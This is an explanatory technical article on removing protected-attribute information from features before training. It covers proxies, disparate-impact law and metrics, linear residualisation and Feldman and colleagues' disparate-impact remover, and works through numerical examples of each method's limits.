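# Removing protected-attribute information from features before training: linear residualisation, the disparate-impact remover and their limits

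## Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. One family of its methods alters features before a model learns from them, so that they carry less information about a protected attribute. Features are the model's inputs, such as income, postcode and years of schooling. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that decisions should not depend on, either by law or by the designer's choice.

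A simpler remedy, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the column that holds the protected attribute and train on the rest. A lender that does this may still have approval rates that differ by race, even though its model never had access to anyone's race, because features such as location carry much of the same information. For that reason, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, rates the approach as generally insufficient.

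A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that partly or wholly predicts the protected attribute. For example, a first name on a CV often gives away a person's sex. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that a browsing history can also do so, even though no single web page does.

Komiyama and Shimao (2017) observe in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning* that women in Adult, a US census data set, work fewer hours a week on average than men. Suppose a model trained to predict who earns more than $50,000 learns a very crude rule: yes for anyone who works more than 45 hours a week, no for everyone else. The rule doesn't use sex, but if more men than women work such hours, men will still get the favourable answer more often.

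Two different things could be going on here. Hours might matter in their own right, since people who work longer tend to earn more. Or hours might be standing in for sex. If employers paid women less for the same work, then sex itself helps to predict income, and a model without the sex column can recover part of that effect by giving extra weight to hours. For a linear model (one whose score is a weighted sum of the features) the extra weight has an exact form. Let income depend on hours x with weight β and on sex s with weight γ. A least-squares regression on hours alone then gives hours the weight

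β + γ · Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

in a large sample, provided that whatever else affects income is unrelated to hours. The second term is the effect of sex, arriving by way of hours. It disappears only if sex had no effect to begin with or if hours and sex are uncorrelated.

Komiyama and Shimao warn that, because men in the Adult dataset work longer hours than women, a method that equalises their pay would leave men with lower pay per hour. They therefore let the designer name some features as explanatory and leave them unadjusted. Choosing those features is a moral or legal judgement that cannot be settled from the data.

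Deleting the proxies too is difficult, partly because they are hard to find. Features that look harmless individually can reveal the protected attribute in combination. Ceccon and colleagues measure the joint strength of all the proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. They record how often it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so a score of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance and a score of 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. The larger difficulty is that proxies often carry legitimate information as well, which is lost when they are deleted. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) caution that eliminating every correlated feature could drastically reduce the usefulness of the data.

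Deleting the protected attribute sometimes works well. In the lending simulations of *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), it outperformed explicit fairness interventions. But the data were synthetic, and the researchers suggest that their protected attributes may have had weaker links to the other features than real ones do. Deletion should work better when those links are weak, because the remaining features then reveal less about the protected attribute.

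### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is intended or direct discrimination, and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral process has widely different outcomes for different groups. Deleting the protected attribute prevents a model from using it directly, but does not remove the disparate impact that arises through proxies.

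The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965 the company had restricted its Black employees at one North Carolina plant to the lowest-paid department. It then required a high-school diploma for transfer out of that department, and later accepted passes in two aptitude tests instead. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer has good intentions. The company had to show that its requirements were related to job performance. It could not, because white employees without diplomas, hired under the earlier rules, had continued to do the work satisfactorily.

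The usual threshold for disparate impact is the 80% rule, from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Commission is now close to withdrawing those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the rule, enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The diploma figures in *Griggs* give a ratio of 12/34, or about 0.35, which is well below four-fifths. The rule is only a rough guide, however. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on a handful of applicants. Disparate impact is also not illegal in itself, since an employer can plead business necessity (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014,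 *Certifying and removing disparate impact*).

### Measuring disparity

Fairness research uses the ratio behind the 80% rule and two other measures. In an invented example that illustrates all three, a firm trains a model to predict which recruits supervisors will rate as good workers, and tests it on 200 past recruits whose ratings the firm already has.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 100 | 100 |
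| Rated good | 60 | 40 |
| Rated good and selected by the model | 54 | 30 |
| Rated poor | 40 | 60 |
| Rated poor and selected by the model | 6 | 6 |
| Selected in total | 60 | 36 |

The selection-rate ratio is the favourable-decision rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. Here it is 0.36/0.60 = 0.60, well below 0.8.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the same two rates, here 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. When selection is rare, the gap can be small even if the ratio is far from 1. If the model selected 6% of group A and 3.6% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only 2.4 points. When the prediction is a number, such as a salary, the gap is the difference between the groups' mean predictions.

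The equalised odds gap compares the groups' selection rates among people with the same recorded outcome. Among recruits with good ratings, the model selects 54 of 60 in group A (0.90) and 30 of 40 in group B (0.75), so the true-positive rates differ by 0.15. Among those with poor ratings, it selects 6 of 40 (0.15) and 6 of 60 (0.10), so the false-positive rates differ by 0.05. Le Quy and colleagues add the two differences, which gives 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2. Other researchers report only the larger difference, so readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses.

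### Base rates and biased labels

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In the example it is 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and much of the disagreement between the measures comes from that difference. A model that made no mistakes would select exactly the 60 recruits in group A and the 40 in group B with good ratings. Its equalised odds gap would be zero, but its selection-rate ratio would be 0.67, so it would fail the 80% rule. Whenever base rates differ, a perfectly accurate model cannot select both groups at the same rate.

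The records are often open to doubt, which weakens this argument for accepting unequal selection rates. Accuracy is agreement with the labels, which are the outcomes as somebody recorded them. Label bias is error in those labels that affects one group more than another. The model in the table agrees with the supervisors on 172 of 200 recruits, or 86%. Suppose the supervisors underrated ten good workers in group B, so that the group's true base rate is 50%. A model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would score 100% and apply the supervisors' prejudice to every new applicant. A model that selected all the good workers and nobody else would score 95%, because the ten underrated workers would count as mistakes.

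A fall in accuracy after a fairness intervention is hard to interpret because accuracy is measured against labels that may record discriminatory decisions. The intervention may have destroyed useful information. But if the earlier accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions, lower accuracy may be the desired result, as Feldman and colleagues remark. The equalised odds gap also relies on the labels, so it has the same weakness. The selection-rate ratio and the demographic parity gap don't use labels, so they cannot account for real differences between groups.

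Proxies and label bias also make each other worse. Ceccon and colleagues altered training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In different runs, they switched favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, strengthened or removed proxies, or discarded members of the group. Discarding members did less harm than they had expected from the literature, but biased labels combined with proxies could be far more damaging. This makes sense because the model learns the bias from the labels and can use the proxies to apply it without the protected attribute.

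### The data sets

Most of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from a few public sources. Adult contains records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. German Credit describes 1,000 people who took loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict who paid every instalment on time. COMPAS, named after a commercial risk-assessment tool, contains the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the nominal task is to predict who re-offended within two years. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities rather than individuals. It combines census and police-survey data from 1990 with FBI crime figures from 1995 (*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, 2025), and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime. In *Retiring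 Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built five newer tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey. The tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time, and the income task alone has 1.66 million records for 2018.

Base rates differ between groups in all of these sources. The rates below come from Ceccon and colleagues. The last column is the second rate divided by the first, which is the selection-rate ratio that a model with no errors would have.

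| Data set | Favourable outcome | Groups | Base rates | Ratio with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Men / women | 31% / 11% | 0.36 |
| German Credit | Good credit risk | Over 25 / 25 and under | 73% / 58% | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | No recorded re-offence | White / Black | 61% / 48% | 0.78 |
| Communities and Crime | Low violent crime | White / other | 73% / 18% | 0.25 |
| American Community Survey (employment) | In work | White / other | 57% / 50% | 0.89 |

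Only on the last of these would an error-free model pass the 80% rule.

The older data sets have flaws that limit what one can learn from them. The COMPAS labels record re-arrest, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains, and so depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. German Credit doesn't reliably identify a borrower's sex, because the same code covers women who were married, separated or divorced and men who were single. Many papers have nonetheless reported results by sex on it, and those results mean very little. The problem with Adult is its income cut-off of $50,000, which Ding and colleagues found was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 but at the 89th for women. A standard model was 92.7% accurate on women, against 85% overall, but predicting that every woman earned less than the cut-off would already be right about 89% of the time.

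### Where to intervene

A designer who wants smaller disparities can act at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-training methods change the learning procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for disparity to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes only the model's outputs, such as by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

Komiyama and Shimao point out that pre-processed data can go into any off-the-shelf model, but that pre-processing treats the model as a black box and so has to change the data drastically, which tends to reduce accuracy. In-training methods tend to perform better, but they require reworking each learning algorithm separately. The size of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy also depends on the task. Ding and colleagues ran one method of each type on a reconstruction of Adult with an adjustable income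 cut-off, and found that demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Results on the standard version of Adult may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by enforcing fairness.

Linear residualisation and the disparate-impact remover are both pre-processing methods. Linear residualisation subtracts from each feature the part that a regression on the protected attribute can predict, while the disparate-impact remover gives each feature the same distribution in every group. Both methods need the protected attribute, which fairness through unawareness deletes. For example, removing the influence of sex from working hours requires knowing each worker's sex.

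## How linear residualisation works, step by step

Linear residualisation has two stages. The first uses least squares to predict each feature from the protected attribute. The second trains the model on the residuals, the parts of the features that the first stage did not predict. Komiyama and Shimao published the procedure in 2017 as the "two-stage discrimination remover". It takes only a few lines of code.

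Let S be a table of the protected attributes in the training data, with one row per person and one column per attribute. Centre it, which means subtracting each column's average from that column. Let X be the matching table of the other features. Then:

1. Compute B = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX. Each column of B holds the weights that best predict one feature from the protected attributes.
2. Replace X with the residuals, U = X − SB.
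3. Train a model on U to predict the outcome, leaving S out.
4. For a new person with protected attributes s and features x, centre s with the averages from the training data, compute u = x − sB with the stored B, and give u to the model.

The first two steps do not use the outcome, so a designer can adjust a data set once and use it for several prediction tasks. The fourth step requires a lender to know each applicant's protected attribute when it makes a decision, not only when it builds the model. (Whether it may lawfully use that knowledge is a separate question.) The subtraction also relies on averages from the training data, so if one group's working hours rise after training, B will still reflect the old hours.

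When the data don't include the protected attribute, Lin and Booth (2026, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*) estimate it with a mixture model, which sorts people into clusters by their features. Each person's cluster membership probabilities then replace S. This makes the residuals uncorrelated with the estimated clusters. Whether they are also uncorrelated with race or sex depends on how well the clusters match the real groups, and Lin and Booth leave the size of that error for future work.

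### Subtracting group means

With one binary attribute, the least-squares prediction of a feature from group membership is the group's mean for that feature, so the residual is the feature minus that mean.

Suppose the men in a data set work 42 hours a week on average and the women 36. A woman who works 40 hours gets an adjusted value of +4, and a man who works 40 hours gets −2. The adjusted feature is the difference between a person's hours and the average for their sex.

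S must be centred unless the first regression has an intercept, which has the same effect. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, with neither centring nor an intercept, the regression predicts zero hours for every woman, because zero times any weight is zero. It subtracts 42 from the men's hours and nothing from the women's, so the men average 0 and the women 36, and the "adjusted" feature separates the sexes far better than the original did. Komiyama and Shimao's printed algorithm has no centring step, although their proof that the correlation disappears requires one. An intercept in the second stage does not correct for the missing centring.

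The Correlation Remover in Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, does centre S, so it keeps each feature's overall mean. In this example, both sexes then have a mean of 39 hours. The woman who works 40 hours gets 43, and the man who works the same hours gets 37. These values are the earlier residuals plus 39, and a linear model with an intercept makes the same predictions from them as from the residuals.

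### Other kinds of protected attribute

An attribute with several categories needs several columns. *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) uses one column of zeros and ones for every category except the last, so an attribute with five categories takes four columns. The regression then subtracts each category's mean.

Leaving out some of those columns changes what the procedure removes. Fairlearn's user guide *Preprocessing* gives an example using hospital records of diabetes patients, in which the only protected column records whether a patient is African American. The Correlation Remover reduces that column's correlation with length of stay, earlier inpatient days and Medicare coverage to zero. But the example treats patients of all other races as a single group, so any differences among them remain.

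S can include several attributes, for instance sex and age group. The regression then subtracts one amount for sex and another for age group, which may not fit every combination of the two. Suppose a feature averages 4 among older women and 10 among older men, younger women and younger men, with all four groups the same size. After the adjustment, women and men have the same mean, and so do older and younger people, but older women and younger men average 3 points less than the other two groups. Adding a column that marks older women would fix this, but the number of such columns grows quickly, since ten binary attributes have 1,024 combinations. He and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method, unlike some others, does not have to estimate something separately for each combination, but without such estimates, gaps like the one in this example can remain.

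The method also works for a numerical attribute such as age. Regressing a feature on age fits a straight line, and the residual is the distance from that line. Any curved relationship with age remains in the residuals. If earnings rise until the age of 50 and then fall at the same rate, the best line through them may be flat, and the procedure then removes none of the age pattern. One remedy is to add a column for the square of age to the regression.

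A more general remedy is to replace the line with a flexible model. Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, uses a technique from econometrics in which machine learning models subtract the influence of protected attributes from both the features and the outcome. These first-stage models are fitted on one part of the data and applied to another to avoid overfitting. The method assumes that protected attributes do not interact with the other features in their effect on the outcome. It adds little when the only protected attribute is binary, because the group mean is then already the best prediction any first stage could make.

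### Where the procedure came from

Komiyama and Shimao adapted two-stage least squares, a standard tool in econometrics. Economists use it to estimate the effect of x on y when they suspect that x is correlated with unmeasured causes of y. They find a third variable that is related to x but not to those causes, predict x from it, and use the prediction in place of x. Linear residualisation has the same first stage, but it then subtracts the prediction from x and keeps the remainder.

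Komiyama and Shimao added two steps to their algorithm when they tested it. For a binary attribute, they dropped every feature that was constant within one of the groups, since such a feature comes close to revealing membership. They also rescaled the residuals so that both groups had the same variance. Subtracting means does not remove differences in spread, which can be large. In Communities and Crime, for example, unemployment varies far more among communities with a large Black population than among the rest. Fairlearn's formula does not include this rescaling, so Komiyama and Shimao's results may not apply to its Correlation Remover.

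He and colleagues reached the same formula by geometry. They treat each feature as an arrow with one coordinate per person. Once the features are centred, two of them are uncorrelated exactly when their arrows meet at right angles. Subtracting from x its projection onto the protected attributes therefore leaves a feature that is uncorrelated with all of them:

r = (I − P)x, where P = S(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ

Of all the features that are uncorrelated with the protected attributes, r has the highest correlation with the original x. In that sense, the procedure changes the data as little as possible. On three benchmark data sets, He and colleagues found that the adjusted features had an average correlation of more than 0.99 with the originals.

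That number is high because the typical feature in these data sets was only a weak proxy, so there was little to subtract from it. If a feature has a correlation of ρ with a single protected attribute, its residual has a correlation of √(1 − ρ²) with the original feature. A value of 0.993 therefore corresponds to a ρ of about 0.12. A strong proxy changes much more. At ρ = 0.7, the residual's correlation with the original feature is also about 0.7.

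He et al. present the adjusted features as suitable for any model, including random forests and neural networks. Komiyama and Shimao intended theirs mainly for linear models. Fairlearn's documentation also recommends mainly linear models, because features can be uncorrelated with the protected attribute and still depend on it.

### Why the weights match a regression that includes the attribute

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem describes exactly how residualisation affects the weights of a linear model fitted by least squares. If we regress x on s and keep the residual u, then regressing y on u alone gives u the same weight that x gets when we regress y on x and s together.

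This is because when a designer deletes s, a feature gains extra weight in proportion to its covariance with s. The residual u has no covariance with s, so it gains none. The same holds with many features, as He et al. prove for their adjusted features. They report that in logistic regression, where the proof fails, the weights are similar but not equal.

So a designer who residualises the features gets the same weights as a model that controls for the protected attribute, without including the attribute in the second stage. The predictions differ, because those weights now multiply the residualised features instead of the originals.

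### Four models of the same data

An invented example makes the difference concrete. An employer wants to predict a performance rating y from years of experience x. Two groups of equal size have average experience of 10 years (s = 1) and 6 years (s = 0), and within each group the variance is 4. Ratings follow

y = 2x + 5s + noise

so members of the first group get five more points than equally experienced members of the second. The employer can include s in the model, drop it, include it while fitting the model but then set it to its average of 0.5 for everyone, or residualise x. In the table, the gap is the difference between the groups' mean predictions. The added error is the increase in mean squared error over the model that includes s. The last two columns give the predictions for two people who both have nine years of experience.

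| Model | Prediction | Gap | Added error | 9 years, s = 1 | 9 years, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s included | 2x + 5s | 13 | 0 | 23 | 18 |
| s dropped | 2.625x − 2.5 | 10.5 | 3.125 | 21.125 | 21.125 |
| s fitted, then averaged | 2x + 2.5 | 8 | 6.25 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| x residualised | 2(x − group mean) + 18.5 | 0 | 42.25 | 16.5 | 24.5 |

Four extra years of experience, at two points each, account for 8 points of the full 13-point gap, and group membership itself accounts for the other 5.

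Dropping s removes only half of those 5 points. The covariance of x and s is 1 and the variance of x is 8, so the weight on experience rises from 2 to 2 + 5 × 1/8 = 2.625. The extra 0.625 arises because experience acts as a proxy for group membership. Over a four-year difference in experience, this extra weight restores 2.5 points of the gap.

Fitting the model with s and then replacing s with its average stops experience from acting as a proxy for group membership. Experience keeps its proper weight of 2, everyone gets the same 2.5 points for group membership, and the remaining gap of 8 comes entirely from the difference in experience. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this approach for models used to set prices or decide eligibility, and illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers.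 The employer needs the protected attribute only for training, which is a practical advantage over residualisation. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did something similar while developing a tool to predict re-offending. Its analysis controlled for race and county, but neither counts towards a defendant's score.

Residualisation removes both the proxy role and the 8 points. The weight on experience is 2 again, as the theorem implies, but the feature now has the same mean in both groups, so the predictions do too. This is why it reduces accuracy so much more. Each group's predictions are off by 6.5 points on average, which adds 6.5² = 42.25 to the error. Experience still improves the predictions because it distinguishes between people in the same group. Predicting 18.5 for everybody would also close the gap, but would add 58.25 to the error.

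Dropping s and residualising differ most when the protected attribute has no effect of its own. Without the 5s term in the equation, there is no proxy role to remove, so dropping s adds no error and leaves a gap of 8 points that is due to experience alone. Residualisation would still close that gap, but would add 16 to the error. For this case, Lin and Booth derive the share of the outcome's variance that the feature explains before and after residualisation. Their formulas imply that residualising halves this share in the example.

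### Which differences should go?

Of the two people with nine years of experience, the one with s = 0 now gets a prediction eight points higher (last row of the table), although in the data such people receive ratings five points lower. This happens because the adjusted feature contains only the difference between a person's experience and their group's average, and nine years is well above average in one group and slightly below average in the other.

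Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, criticise earlier fairness research for overlooking this effect because it compared group averages without looking at individual predictions. They illustrate the effect with 1,000 invented loans, where the task is to predict default from education and group A is better educated than group B.

| | A, low education | B, low education | A, high education | B, high education |
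|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 150 | 450 | 300 | 100 |
| Share that defaulted | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicted, group fitted and then left out | 45.5% | 45.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Predicted, education residualised | 53.5% | 39% | 23.5% | 9% |

In the third row, people with the same education get the same prediction. In the fourth, both groups have the same average predicted risk, but at each level of education the model predicts a higher risk for members of group A, although they defaulted less often.

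Johnson and colleagues think whether this is fair depends on why the groups differ in education. If the difference is benign, they call education a legitimate feature, and borrowers with equal education should get equal predictions. If one group had worse access to schooling, education is a suspect feature, and it makes sense to judge people against others who had the same opportunities. They compare this to university admissions, where selectors may judge an applicant's test score against others from the same state because average scores differ so much between states.

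Their answer seems correct, so residualising a feature does more than the phrase "removing proxy information" suggests. Pope and Sydnor's method is enough for a designer who worries only that experience might stand in for sex. Residualisation suits a designer who also believes that the average difference in experience should not count.

### Features left unadjusted on purpose

The designer can residualise some features and leave others unadjusted. Komiyama and Shimao's explanatory features skip the first stage and enter the second unchanged. In an experiment on the Communities and Crime dataset, they left the percentage of divorced women and the percentage of recent immigrants unadjusted.

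However, the second stage leaves out the protected attribute, so an explanatory feature that is correlated with it becomes a proxy again. Suppose the employer in the example declares experience to be explanatory. The model then regresses ratings on unadjusted experience without s (the second row of the table), and the gap is 10.5 points. The difference in experience justifies only 8 of those points.

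Johnson and colleagues' procedure avoids this. It residualises the suspect features and leaves the legitimate ones unchanged. It then fits the model with the protected attribute included, but removes the attribute when making predictions, so the legitimate features contribute only their own effect.

### Removing only part of the correlation

Fairlearn also lets the user adjust all the features part of the way. Its setting alpha mixes the residualised features with the originals:

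adjusted features = alpha × residualised features + (1 − alpha) × original features

In Fairlearn, the default of 1 removes all the correlation, and 0 leaves the features unchanged. The equivalent setting in the method of He et al., λ, runs in the opposite direction, so 0 means full removal. A value of 1 carried over from Fairlearn to their method will therefore remove nothing.

With alpha at 0.5, the difference in average experience in the employer's data falls from 4 years to 2. Experience is still correlated with group membership and can still act as a proxy for it, so the weight on experience rises from 2.625 to 2.9, which partly offsets the adjustment. The gap in mean predictions is therefore 2 × 2.9 = 5.8 points, about 45% smaller than the 10.5 points when the employer only drops s (alpha at 0). The added error is 16.2, a third of what full residualisation would add, so moving alpha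 from 0.5 to 1 adds about twice as much error as moving it from 0 to 0.5.

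## How the disparate-impact remover works, and how it differs

The disparate-impact remover of Feldman and colleagues ranks people on a feature, such as a test score, within their own group, then gives everyone at the same rank the same new value, regardless of group. Every group then has the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. The method is not a regression, and it leaves the labels unchanged.

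### A confusion of names

Several papers confuse the disparate-impact remover with linear residualisation. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) credit the Correlation Remover to Feldman and colleagues, but the procedure in their appendix is Fairlearn's least-squares regression. A reader who follows their citation would take their results as evidence about the disparate-impact remover, which they did not test. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods, refers to the disparate-impact remover's "ability to decorrelate" features from protected attributes, which better describes linear residualisation.

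Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, make a different mistake when they write that the remover "modifies the input data labels". It modifies the features and leaves the labels unchanged. Massaging is the method that changes labels, and they describe it correctly a few lines earlier.

Other researchers distinguish the two methods. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025), for example, tests them separately. The names of software functions are a more reliable guide to which method is meant than citations are. Fairlearn's Correlation Remover performs linear residualisation, while AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, and MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, a MATLAB function, both implement the method of Feldman and colleagues.

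### Certifying that a data set is safe

Feldman and colleagues started from the problem of checking a decision-maker whose algorithm is secret. In their example, Alice uses such an algorithm to hire people, and Bob must use the applicants' data to work out whether it could have a disparate impact. They argue that if Bob cannot predict the protected attribute from the other features, then no algorithm that uses only those features can have a disparate impact.

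The argument works because a hiring rule with a disparate impact can be used to predict the protected attribute. Suppose Alice's algorithm selects 50% of men and 40% of women. Bob could guess that everyone it selects is a man and everyone else is a woman. He would be wrong about 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The average of these two error rates, 0.45, is the balanced error rate. Guessing at random gives 0.5. Calling everyone a man also gives 0.5, even if 90% of the applicants are men, so this measure is more useful here than ordinary accuracy.

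Selection rates of 50% and 40% are exactly at the limit of the 80% rule. More generally, let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that a rule selects. At the limit, the rule selects a share β/0.8 = 1.25β of the other group, and the balanced error rate of Bob's guess is

½ × [(1 − 1.25β) + β] = 1/2 − β/8

If the rule selects even more of the other group, Bob's error is even lower. So any rule that fails the 80% rule predicts the protected attribute with a balanced error rate below 1/2 − β/8. To certify a data set, Bob trains a model to predict the protected attribute with the lowest balanced error rate he can achieve. If the lowest possible error is above 1/2 − β/8, no rule with that β can fail the 80% rule.

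In practice, Bob cannot be sure that he has found the best predictor. Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and weight the data so that both groups count equally. A better classifier might find a pattern that this one missed, and the data set would then no longer be certified.

A second difficulty is that the theorem becomes vacuous as β approaches 0, because the threshold approaches 0.5, the error of a random guess. The threshold is 0.45 when β is 0.4, 0.495 when β is 0.04, and 0.4995 when β is 0.004. A very selective rule can therefore have a large disparate impact but reveal almost nothing about group membership. Bob could not distinguish an error of 0.4995 from one of 0.5 with a sample of ordinary size.

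A certificate for one value of β therefore does not cover smaller values. If the best possible predictor has a balanced error rate of 0.46, the data set passes for β = 0.4, where the threshold is 0.45. But a more selective employer might hire 12% of men and 4% of women from the same applicants. The selection-rate ratio would then be 0.33, and the balanced error rate would be (0.88 + 0.04)/2 = 0.46, no lower than the best possible predictor's. Feldman and colleagues overstate their certificate when they describe it as a guarantee for any classifier.

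They also suggest that a firm could escape detection by interviewing many members of the protected group and hiring none of them, because this lowers β. That doesn't seem right. If the firm still hires 50% of men but only 8% of women, the ratio drops to 0.16 and the balanced error rate to 0.29, which makes the discrimination much easier to detect. A low β hides discrimination only if the firm also hires only a small share of men.

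*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) avoids the dependence on β by weighting the two kinds of error differently. For the 80% rule, mistakes about the disadvantaged group get a weight of 5/9 and mistakes about the other group get 4/9. A decision rule then meets the 80% rule exactly when its weighted error is at least 4/9 (about 0.444), whatever share it selects. The selective employer's rule has a weighted error of 0.413, so it fails.

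del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, work out how low the balanced error rate can go for a given data set. The minimum is

½ × (1 − total variation distance)

where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of feature values. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Only when it is 0 can Bob rule out disparate impact for every classifier and every β. Full repair therefore aims to give the groups identical distributions.

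### How the repair works

For a single numerical feature, the repair has three steps:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group, expressed as a percentile.
2. For each percentile, look up the value in every group and take the median of those values.
3. Replace each person's value with the median for their percentile.

In symbols, a person in group g with value x gets the new value

F_A⁻¹(F_g(x))

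where F_g(x) is the person's rank within the group and F_A⁻¹(u) is the median, across groups, of the values at rank u.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scores 750 and a man who scores 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they have the same rank (about the 98th percentile, although the paper gives the 95th). The median of two scores is their midpoint, so both get a new score of 625. After the repair, both groups' scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

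The repair never reverses the order of two people in the same group, so an employer can still prefer the stronger of two women or two men. But it can reverse the order of two people in different groups. A woman who scored 600 is half a standard deviation above the women's mean and gets a repaired score of 512.5. She started 100 points ahead of the man who scored 500, and is now 112.5 points behind him. Linear residualisation has the same effect, for the same reason.

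Feldman and colleagues point to a real policy with a similar structure. A Texas law requires the state's university to admit the top ten per cent of every high-school class. The groups are schools rather than races, but the school a student attends is correlated with race.

The repair uses the median because it keeps the total change small. Feldman and colleagues measure change by the earth-mover distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape it into another. Work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. For a single numerical feature, the distance equals the average gap between values at the same rank. The distance between the women's and men's scores is about 150 points, and the repair moves each group about 75. No other distribution shared by both groups would have a smaller sum of distances from the original two.

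With only two groups, however, many targets give the same sum. For example, the sum is also 150 points if the men are moved all the way to the women's distribution. The midpoint is a convention that splits the change equally between the groups, regardless of their sizes. Del Barrio and colleagues instead weight the groups by size and minimise the squared distance. If 80% of the test-takers were women, their target would have a mean of 520, and the two high scorers would get 700 instead of 625. Fewer people's scores would change by a large amount.

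The method needs some approximation on real data, because groups of different sizes don't have a value at every rank. Feldman and colleagues divide each group into as many equal buckets as the smallest group has members, and use the median of each bucket as its value. MathWorks uses at most 100 quantiles. As with linear residualisation, the designer must know each new applicant's group. According to AIF360's documentation, new data will get the same transformation as the training data only if the distribution within each group is the same in both.

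### Partial repair

A full repair is likely to make predictions less accurate, so Feldman and colleagues offer two ways to repair values partially. Both have a setting λ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair).

The geometric version takes a weighted average:

new value = λ × fully repaired value + (1 − λ) × original value

With λ at 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. The difference between the group means falls from 150 points to 75, and the difference between the standard deviations falls from 50 to 25. Ranks within each group stay the same, and each group's distribution moves exactly a fraction λ of its earth-mover distance to the target. MathWorks implements this version.

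The combinatorial version moves a value along the list of values that occur in the data. Suppose the recorded savings are $1,000, $1,200, $1,500, $9,000 and $10,000, and full repair would take someone from $10,000 to $1,000. Half repair would give $1,500, the middle value in the list, whereas the geometric version would give $5,500. The combinatorial version is useful for ordered categories, such as levels of education, where a value between two categories may have no meaning. But it can reverse the order of two people in the same group, and Feldman and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that a larger λ makes the protected attribute harder to predict. The two versions performed similarly in their experiments.

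del Barrio and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which applies to the geometric version. It reduces the earth-mover distance between groups, but predictability depends on the total variation distance, and that may not fall at all. Put in terms of test scores, their example has one group spread evenly between 400 and 500 and another between 900 and 1,000. Full repair would move both to the range from 650 to 750. With λ at 0.8, the first group moves to 600–700 and the second to 700–800. The groups are much closer together but still don't overlap, so a single cut-off at 700 identifies everyone's group. An 80% repair has left the protected attribute perfectly predictable.

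The same is true of Fairlearn's alpha. When the two groups are equally large and differ only by a shift, as they do here, mixing residualised features with the originals gives exactly the same values as geometric repair.

Random repair, an alternative to geometric repair, gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise leaves the original. This guarantees a total variation distance of at most 1 − λ. With λ at 0.8, the lowest possible balanced error rate in the example is 0.4, compared with 0 under geometric repair, but a fifth of the people keep scores that reveal their group. Chance also decides whose score changes, so two applicants from the same group with the same score can get different values, which would be hard to justify to the one who loses out.

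### Comparison with linear residualisation

If groups differ only by a shift, the two methods do nearly the same thing. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, analyse two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions, different means and the same variance. The quantile method moves both groups to the midpoint of their means and leaves their variance unchanged. Linear residualisation would also remove only the difference in means.

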